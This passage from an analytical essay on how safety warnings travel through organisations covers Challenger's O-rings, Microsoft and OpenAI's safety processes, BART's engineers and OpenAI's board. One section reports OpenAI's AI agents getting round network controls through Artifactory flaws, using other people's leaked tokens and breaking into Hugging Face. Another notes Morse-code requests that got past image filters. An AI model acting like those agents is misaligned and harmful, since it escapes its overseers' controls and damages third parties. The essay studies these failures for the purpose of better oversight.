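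Thiokol granted Boisjoly's main request on 20 August, when Lund announced a task force. The day before, managers from Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings. They listed every known case of erosion and called the weak backup seal in the joints between segments "most critical". They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks, so headquarters learned of the hazard and received the contractor's assurance together. Boisjoly's much blunter warning apparently did not go beyond Thiokol in Utah.

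The task force struggled, and on 1 October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He told colleagues he thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to list the O-ring problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, who prepared the request, testified that he did it "because I was asked to". He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. The system showed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it the quality staff did not raise the O-rings at Challenger's readiness reviews.

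Mulloy had also imposed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of the O-rings, then waived it for every flight, which is consistent with Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalisation of deviance. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, his superior at the top of the launch chain, never knew of the constraint.

### The night of 27 January 1986

The forecast temperature for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern, and engineers in Utah decided it was. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, arranged for them to present their case. He told them to involve Lund because he wanted engineers rather than programme managers to make the decision.

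At 8:45 in the evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part in a teleconference. The Thiokol engineers had faxed charts showing the history of O-ring damage, their test results and how cold could slow the seal. Lund gave their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Somebody objected that gas had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

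Mulloy rejected the reasoning and asked Kilminster for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's position, but added he would not launch over the contractor's objection. This meant that Marshall could launch on schedule only if Thiokol changed its mind.

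People at Kennedy remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Mulloy conceded that he might have used some of those words, but doubted anyone in Utah had heard them. He testified that he had argued Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one. That was a fair point about procedure, but it had no bearing on whether the joint would seal.

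Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the Thiokol group took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs, until both concluded that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as it had in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the backup would hold if the primary did not. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour.

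Lund later explained that he and his colleagues had looked for proof that the motor would fail but "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". In previous reviews, Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. Seventeen years later, NASA reversed the burden of proof in the same way when the Columbia engineers asked for pictures.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Witnesses gave conflicting accounts of the pressure. Mason said that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied that NASA had directed Thiokol to reconsider, while McDonald testified that it had. Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed. His account is the most revealing because it does not depend on a threat. A supplier used to defending its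 work to a demanding customer may well take the customer's surprise as a sign that it has made a mistake.

At about 11 o'clock Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects and was Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already made his case and accepted that managers were entitled to decide. The people at Marshall had not heard the engineers' continued opposition, because the lines had been on mute during the private discussion. Hardy asked Thiokol to put the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it.

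Mulloy and Reinartz had less excuse for taking the silence as agreement. McDonald was with them at Kennedy, and he argued for a delay during the break and after the call. He told them he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch in conditions outside the motor's tested range. They answered that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

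### The officials who did not hear

Aldrich was next in the chain. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had suggested early that evening that Reinartz alert him, but Reinartz decided against it. At about 11:30 he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings.

Mulloy defended this by pointing out that no launch rule covered the joint's temperature, and that his project settled many problems without involving Aldrich. He saw Thiokol's objection as a project-level problem that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved. At 5 a.m. the next day, he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, much the same. Lucas was outside the formal launch chain, but he spoke to both Moore and Aldrich before the flight. He knew that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed a launch below 53°F, but he did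 not tell Moore or Aldrich because he had also seen Kilminster's signed document.

Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Officials have a motive to say such things after a disaster, but the commission also judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for a habit of trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upward.

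Another contractor, Rockwell International, did warn Aldrich that morning, but its warning also weakened as it was passed on. Rockwell built the shuttle's orbiter and worried that ice on the launch pad might break loose and damage it. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought the launch unsafe. One of them, Robert Glaysher, told the 9 o'clock meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich understood that Rockwell was not giving unqualified approval, but he did not think it was asking him to stop the launch. The ice did not cause the accident. The commission agreed that Rockwell's position was ambiguous, but it faulted NASA for apparently requiring Rockwell to prove the launch was unsafe when Rockwell had called the ice an unknown.

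Challenger lifted off at 11:38 on 28 January. Hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. All seven astronauts died.

### Were the charts at fault?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers. None of their 13 charts showed temperature against damage for all the earlier flights. The charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two flights, 53°F and 75°F, and gas had passed the primary rings on both. This invited the objection that temperature made no difference. Tufte argued that nobody would have dared to launch if the engineers had plotted damage against temperature for all the flights on a single graph, including the flights without damage.

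The commission made the statistical point eleven years before Tufte, although it directed the criticism at managers. They had compared damaged flights only with one another, and damage had occurred at both ends of the temperature range. When the commission's staff added the undamaged flights, a pattern appeared:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the O-rings |
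|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had no effect, there would be a 35 in 10,626 chance, or about 1 in 300, that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data.

Boisjoly answered Tufte in an article with three co-authors. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) make these objections:

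- The engineers did not have the temperatures. Boisjoly had asked for them in September 1985, along with other data, and received nothing.
- Air temperature would not have been enough. On the cold flight of January 1985 the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F, so someone would have had to work out a ring temperature for each flight from its time on the pad. Tufte's graph mixes the two kinds of temperature.
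- Tufte plotted the wrong thing. His damage score combines erosion, heating and escaped gas, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring might not seal at all. The best evidence for this was the gas that had got past the primary rings. It left thick black soot on the cold flight and a much smaller, light grey trace on the warm one.
- The engineers were not claiming to have proved that cold caused the damage. They argued that nobody should launch far outside the range of past experience while the cause remained unknown.

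Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the first objection is a strong answer to the charge of incompetence, because it is unfair to blame people for leaving out data they had requested and not received. The reply defends the charts less well, and Robison and colleagues concede that the engineers could have presented their case better. The commission's comparison shows how much stronger that case could have been. The engineers might have been able to make a rough version of the comparison using air temperatures, if someone had supplied those temperatures in the autumn.

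Tufte's claim that a graph would have stopped the launch is too strong. The charts had already persuaded Lund and Kilminster, whose approval Marshall needed, and they gave way only after Marshall challenged them. A better graph would have made it harder for them to change their minds. But it could not have shown what would happen at 26°F, since no shuttle had flown with rings anywhere near that cold, and Thiokol's managers had come to believe they needed proof of failure. Aldrich and Moore would not have seen the graph unless Reinartz had told them about the dispute.

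### Where each warning stopped

The time available does not explain why these warnings failed.

| Written warning | Addressed to | Time before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Applegate's memo, 27 June 1972 | His superior at Convair | 614 days |
| NTSB recommendations, 6 July 1972 | The head of the FAA | 605 days |
| Boisjoly's memo, 31 July 1985 | Thiokol's vice-president of engineering | 181 days |
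| Thiokol's charts, 27 January 1986 | Marshall | About 15 hours |

McDonnell Douglas had 20 months to change the floor, but Applegate's warning never left Convair. The final Thiokol warning reached the customer within hours and in considerable detail. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers after hearing them out. Information was lost afterwards, when Mulloy and Reinartz, who had heard the dispute themselves, treated it as already settled.

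The two cases call for different remedies. Convair needed a way to report a hazard without conceding that it would pay, such as a contract term stating that a safety warning is not an admission of fault. That term would not have helped the Thiokol engineers, who had already told the customer. They needed a rule requiring the customer's managers to report both a contractor's original objection and its withdrawal up the chain. Mulloy and Reinartz could have followed that rule by adding one sentence to their call to Aldrich about the ships.

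## Between AI developers and the companies that depend on them

NASA ordered its boosters from Thiokol and reviewed them before every flight. A company that deploys another company's AI model in its product usually has less control over it. The deployer gets a finished model from the developer, adds its own instructions and filters, and sells the result under its own name. One company may have to raise a concern about the product with the other before anyone can work out the cause.

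The details depend on the contract, but the powers usually divide like this:

| Power | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The developer |
| Change the filters that screen requests and outputs | Each company, for its own products |
| Read users' complaints | The deployer, for its own customers |
| Withdraw the product | The deployer. The developer can cut off access if it runs the model itself and the contract allows it |

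Filters cause the most confusion, because the same model can behave well in one product and badly in another with weaker filters. OpenAI used its image generator, DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT, and Microsoft used it in Copilot Designer. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who tested both products, told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer (*Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, 2024). Microsoft could presumably have fixed those problems without OpenAI's help, but others might have required a new version of the model. An engineer who reports a harmful image often cannot tell which kind of problem it is, so each company can sincerely refer the engineer to the other.

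A deployer can also refuse a model based on its own tests, without knowing how the developer trained it. In July 2025 Microsoft's security staff tested Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, shortly after the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler in public posts. TechStory reported that the staff found serious problems and that Microsoft delayed offering the model to the public on Azure, its cloud service.

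### Shane Jones's reports

Jones, a principal software engineering lead, tested DALL-E 3 on his own initiative. On 1 December 2023 he told his managers that he had found a way round some of the guardrails meant to stop it producing violent and explicit images. They had him file the problem in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. In a reply the same day, quoted by GeekWire, the security staff wrote that they monitored Microsoft's network and accounts for cyber threats and that his report did not seem to affect either. They told him to try OpenAI's website and then closed the case.

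Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing back. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 at once. He told his managers about the letter, partly because Microsoft had an observer on that board. According to Jones, his manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it but says he never received the explanation. He later wrote to Microsoft's own board, in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), that he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed the open letter to OpenAI's directors.

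In January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a group that used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. On 30 January, Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington State, and in February he met Senate staff. In an internal post on 14 February that drew more than 70,000 views, he asked colleagues to take Copilot Designer off the market temporarily. On 6 March, he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

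In December Jones had reported a trick that somebody would have to use deliberately, but by March his main complaint was that Copilot Designer added harmful content to innocent requests. When he typed only "car accident", for example, it produced a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He sent Microsoft's board committee a link to more than 200 images that worried him. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes sexualised women without being asked to. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product, and when managers refused, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

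Both companies rejected Jones's original finding. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated and that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image generators. It also said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to him. OpenAI said it had investigated his report immediately and reached the same conclusion about its own safety systems. Microsoft later added that one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI. Jones pointed out that he had used the internal channel on the first day and that Microsoft had closed the case. Neither company addresses the demand to delete the letter in the statements GeekWire quotes.

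The companies may be right about the technique, but the published letters don't describe it in enough detail for an outsider to judge. Their answer doesn't address the later complaint, however, because no one has to bypass a filter to get a harmful image from an innocent request. If OpenAI did investigate at once, it apparently didn't tell Jones, who had sent the report. He took the silence as a reason to go public.

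Jones's concern met at least two of the outcomes defined earlier, and possibly three. The security staff treated it as outside their remit, which is close to a downgrade. He also sent several reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, through an email address that reached five employees, and received no case number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer then told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. Finally, Jones met the managers responsible for Copilot Designer. By his account they heard him out, but they kept the product on sale without the warnings he wanted, which counts as overruling him.

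Jones can be criticised for giving OpenAI only five days before he published, which is short even for a simple software flaw, although he did not reveal the technique. He also asked for a popular product to be withdrawn completely when better filters might have been enough. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, records that Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer but that some users who tried requests like his could no longer get the images. This suggests that Microsoft had a smaller remedy available, though it apparently used it only after press coverage. OpenAI eventually met Jones and later thanked him publicly for finding that requests in Morse code could get past its image filters. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter. Neither it nor Microsoft's board has announced any action in response, and Jones still works at Microsoft.

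### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to settle safety questions between them. According to Microsoft (2023), the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels above which a model needed a review before release. GPT-4 was the first model to exceed those levels. OpenAI (2023) described the board as approving decisions "by either party" to deploy such a model. The board had no authority over training.

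OpenAI also disclosed that Microsoft was the only outside party with which it shared the weights of its most capable models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so Microsoft could presumably run such a model on its own computers. In that case, Microsoft needed the board's approval only because it had agreed to ask for it.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said the joint board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. His account was partly second-hand, since others had told him that the approval was missing.

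A user may have given an early warning about Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Fortune (2023) found a post dated 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India complained that a chatbot called Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the exchange, but the new Bing gave journalists similar replies after Microsoft launched it in February 2023. It is not clear which model produced the reply in the post, or whether anyone at OpenAI saw the complaint. OpenAI's staff had no particular reason to check Microsoft's forum.

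Microsoft's account of the test changed. In February 2023 a spokeswoman said that Sydney was an old name for a feature based on "earlier models", which Microsoft had begun testing in India in late 2020. In June 2024 a spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. By 8 August 2024 Microsoft had reversed its denial, according to a letter from two members of Congress to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places Microsoft's confirmation after a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, but the letter shows that it came at least 20 months earlier. Shaw may not have known which model a test two years earlier had used. If so, Microsoft's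 records of its deployments were too poor to answer a basic safety question quickly.

The test itself may have done little damage. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model had not posed a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), she worried about the precedent, because she wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. It seems right to judge the test by the precedent it set, because a company that skips a review on the grounds that the risk is low is making the decision that the joint review was meant to make.

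Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. Madhyamam, citing the New Yorker, adds that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test. If these reports are accurate, Microsoft overruled OpenAI's concerns, although the joint board was supposed to prevent either company from settling such a disagreement alone.

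Other people at OpenAI had trouble finding out what the board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. AI Directory reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers thought a new model did not need the safety board's review. A director heard about the Indian test from an employee instead of from Altman, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. A written record of each decision, sent to both companies' directors, would have made all three problems much less likely. Somebody would have noticed that the test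 lacked approval, although the record would not have stopped Microsoft from running it.

### JFrog and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had to notify two other companies, Hugging Face and JFrog, of what its AI agents had done. JFrog makes Artifactory, the program behind the internal software store that the agents had taken over. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory one day after finding the takeover, but took much longer to notify Hugging Face after the first warning signs inside OpenAI.

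| | JFrog | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI had to report | A flaw in JFrog's software | A break-in by OpenAI's agents |
| OpenAI recognised the problem | 5 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI told the company | 6 July | 20 July |
| Time from recognition to notification | 1 day | Same day |
| Time since an OpenAI team saw agents online, about 26 May | 41 days | 55 days |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, 56 days after that first internal observation. The delay in reporting the Hugging Face break-in was shorter, because the agents broke in only between 11 and 13 July.

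Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing where it came from. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity on their own systems, and they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them, and had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible through its request to replace the credentials.

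The two companies had therefore been in touch for three days while each held part of the evidence. OpenAI mentions no exchange of technical details on 17 July. If Hugging Face had already found the server's address, sending it to OpenAI might have settled the matter that day. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

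OpenAI could notify JFrog quickly partly because the software industry has an established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company reproduces the flaw, writes a fix and agrees on a publication date with the finder, so that users can protect themselves before attackers learn the details. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, known as a CVE, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. If the company does not respond, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, generally allows 90 days.

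OpenAI's dealings with JFrog largely fit this pattern. The two companies reproduced the flaws together and checked that the patches worked. One flaw that the agents had exploited was later assigned the identifier CVE-2026-66384.

The procedure works less well for an AI model's behaviour. A model may misbehave only occasionally, as in 6 of 200 runs in Ruth's invented case, so the company that receives the report may fail to reproduce the problem. The fix may require retraining, which takes longer than a patch and can introduce other faults. Responsibility may be unclear, as Jones found. A trick that triggers the misbehaviour may also work on competitors' models, so reporting it to one developer leaves the others exposed. In 2023 OpenAI launched a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but excluded model safety problems because, it said, they were not separate bugs it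 could fix directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid for some methods of getting round their models' safeguards, but these programmes cover specific kinds of misuse, not bad behaviour in general.

Most of the delay in telling Hugging Face came from the earlier failure to see what the agents were doing and pass it on, not from the lack of such a procedure. OpenAI's staff told Hugging Face the same day they understood that their agents were responsible. The procedure for reporting software flaws also depended on someone recognizing the problem. Agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet by 26 May, but OpenAI records no report to JFrog before 6 July.

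The strongest counterargument is that a procedure can help people recognise a problem by telling them what to look for and what to ask next. In early July the responders treated the problem as compromised software, so they secured Artifactory and told its manufacturer, JFrog. But the agents were still inclined to look for ways out. By 9 July, two days after the tests resumed, an agent had got round the network controls through other weak points in Artifactory. JFrog could not have prevented this by fixing the flaw OpenAI had reported, because the report did not cover what OpenAI's agents would try next.

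A procedure for model behaviour would have required OpenAI to consider who else its agents might harm, and the evidence already pointed to Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent had searched for a file using a Hugging Face user's access token, a kind of password that somebody had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but it was still a reason to warn Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were using other people's tokens on its platform. OpenAI does not say when its staff first learned of these episodes, so a duty to report them in May might have achieved nothing unless somebody also had the job of reading what the agents did.

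### Agreements between developers

In 2023 OpenAI said it had started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that AI companies could tell one another confidentially about dangerous capabilities. The group would begin with risks such as biological weapons, self-replication, deception and manipulation, and companies would share test results and other evidence too risky to publish. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

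Confidentiality makes it easier for competitors to admit problems. It also prevents outsiders from learning how often members use the agreement, or whether anyone has changed a model because of a warning. A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a weakness that its rivals have not noticed, much as Convair had financial reasons to keep quiet about the DC-10.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open approach in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's public models for unsafe behaviour and both published the results. A competitor's researchers have the expertise to find subtle faults and little reason to play them down. But each company had agreed to the exercise, and because the tests covered only released models, they could not have revealed what an unreleased model was doing inside OpenAI's own test environment.

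*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure closer to the one for software. Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI system would fill in a standard report. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company that the flaw might affect, including those that had built products on the model. Jones could then have sent one report to Microsoft and OpenAI together, and neither could have closed the case by referring him to the other. The companies could still have decided that he was wrong, and a centre that accepts reports from everyone would have to handle many trivial ones.

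The proposal mainly concerns flaws that outsiders find. In July 2026 OpenAI's own staff had the evidence. Hugging Face, the company at risk, had not deployed the model that attacked it and was not a member of the Forum when the Forum announced its agreement. An agreement that covered Hugging Face would have to require developers to warn any company whose systems their agents enter or try to enter, whether or not the two do business. It would also need a deadline that runs from the first sign of such activity, because OpenAI would easily have met one that ran from 20 July.

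## Reaching the board of directors

A company's executives normally decide whether to stop a test, delay a release or warn another company. The board of directors can overrule them, order an investigation, demand documents and replace the chief executive.

Directors usually work part-time and get most of their information from those same executives, who prepare the board's papers. The law in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets directors rely in good faith on what officers tell them. But directors must also try to set up some way of hearing about serious risks. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claim go ahead. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The parties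 settled for $237.5 million.

### An employee's choices

Ruth's manager has left her message in his inbox. She has four ways to reach her company's directors.

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Through senior management | Executives can check the claim and may fix the problem themselves | They may have made the decision she disputes |
| Through a safety committee of the board | Its members expect technical reports and have time to read them | Executives usually choose what it sees |
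| By an anonymous channel | It hides her name | A small team can guess who wrote the report |
| Directly to a director | Her own words arrive | The director may be unable to judge them, and she is exposed |

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that two OpenAI employees tried the first route by emailing top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep model releases on time. OpenAI's own account of the incident mentions no such warning. If the report is right, executives overruled at least one security concern before the attack. It is not publicly known whether any director saw the emails.

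An anonymous channel works better if the people who run it can ask the sender questions. For example, people who file an online report with the BART Office of the Inspector General choose a PIN and receive a case number, then use both to check progress and exchange messages, according to the office's *Whistleblower* page. OpenAI's board announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, and California law now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel.

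### Three engineers at BART

The Bay Area Rapid Transit District, the public agency that runs BART, had a board of twelve directors in the early 1970s, four from each of its three counties. The district had hired PBTB, a consortium of three engineering firms, to manage construction. PBTB gave Westinghouse a $26 million contract for the automatic train control.

Three BART engineers came to doubt that anyone was supervising this work properly. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group that was developing the controls. Starting in April 1969, he sent his superiors five memos. In one report he predicted that once the whole system was running, a fault would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, got vague spoken replies to his memos and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Robert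 Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, complained about how BART and PBTB oversaw installation and testing. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger reconstructed the story from more than 40 documents and found that managers had not acted on any of these complaints.

In November 1971 the three confidentially gave written material to Daniel Helix, one of the directors. Hjortsvang later described this as a last attempt to get management's attention. According to Friedlander, he thought the worst thing Helix could do was go public. Helix consulted two other directors, gave a report to the whole board and BART's top managers, and then told the press.

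The board held a public meeting on 24 or 25 February 1972. Edward Burfine, a consulting engineer, presented the criticisms, and representatives of PBTB and Westinghouse defended their work. The directors backed management by ten votes to two, though one of Unger's sources gives eight to two. Managers then identified the three engineers who had gone to Helix and, about a week after the meeting, told them to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART fired them without giving written reasons. Hjortsvang said the general manager, B. R. Stokes, accused them of disloyalty. BART declined to discuss the dismissals, so Unger, who sympathises with the engineers, mostly gives their side.

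BART began carrying passengers on 11 September 1972. On 2 October, a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont station, injuring a few people but killing nobody. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* traces the accident to a short circuit in a transistor, which corrupted a speed command and made the train accelerate when it should have slowed down. Nothing in Unger's accounts suggests that the engineers had predicted this fault, and Hjortsvang's best-known forecast was of faults that would stop trains. But their broader complaint, that nobody was properly overseeing the development of the controls, proved correct. In January 1973 three distinguished engineers reported to the state senate that the engineering was substandard.

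The board had the authority to act, heard the criticism and rejected it, so it appears to have overruled the concern. But the directors could also only partly use the criticism, because they had to choose between the views of a consultant and those of the firms that had built the system. Unger mentions no attempt to get independent advice, which the senate's panel delivered within a year of the vote.

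Independent experts were hard to find. Bruder had telephoned the California Society of Professional Engineers just before the board met. Members of its local chapter investigated and supported the three, and the society's report to the state senate led to the official inquiries. Some of the society's officers then accused the chapter of breaking a rule against criticising other engineers. The society rejected the charge, but it dropped out of the case late in 1972, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the consortium.

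The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for honouring that duty breaks the contract. The IEEE took no side on the facts. Shortly afterwards the engineers settled for a reported $75,000, so the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention.

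### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or research secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his account of what followed. He showed the memo to colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of directors. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders made clear that they were very unhappy with him. HR gave him a formal warning.

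The directors may already have known about the incident. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that executives had told the board. If Aschenbrenner meant the same breach, his memo added an employee's judgement that the company was still exposed.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. Woo and Palazzolo reported that the company accused him of leaking information. The accusation concerned a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, but he says the company had already published a similar timetable. He also says the company told him it was firing him,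 rather than warning him again, because of his memo to the board. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

Both accounts may be partly true. The shared document could have started the disciplinary case, and the earlier warning could have made the penalty heavier. The written warning would help settle this, but neither side has published it. The company may also have had other reasons to distrust him, since he was one of the few employees who had not signed a 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accusation against the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, although no public evidence suggests that they had gone to the board.

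Aschenbrenner's concern did reach the board, and by his account directors acted on it. Executives had already read the memo, so they could easily tell where the board's questions came from. Helix had likewise exposed his sources by acting on what they told him. A director who wants to protect an employee may need to ask management for all its recent security assessments, so that the request does not single out one document.

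### What OpenAI's directors had not been told

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its members had learned from others about the unapproved test in India and the missing approvals for GPT-4's enhancements. In May 2024 Helen Toner, who had been one of the directors, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

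In *The Economist*, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected Toner's account. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable answer about ChatGPT, since few people expected it to matter so much. Toner's complaint about the safety processes is more serious, because a board with wrong information about those processes cannot tell whether they work.

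Senior staff supplied much of the evidence against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him.

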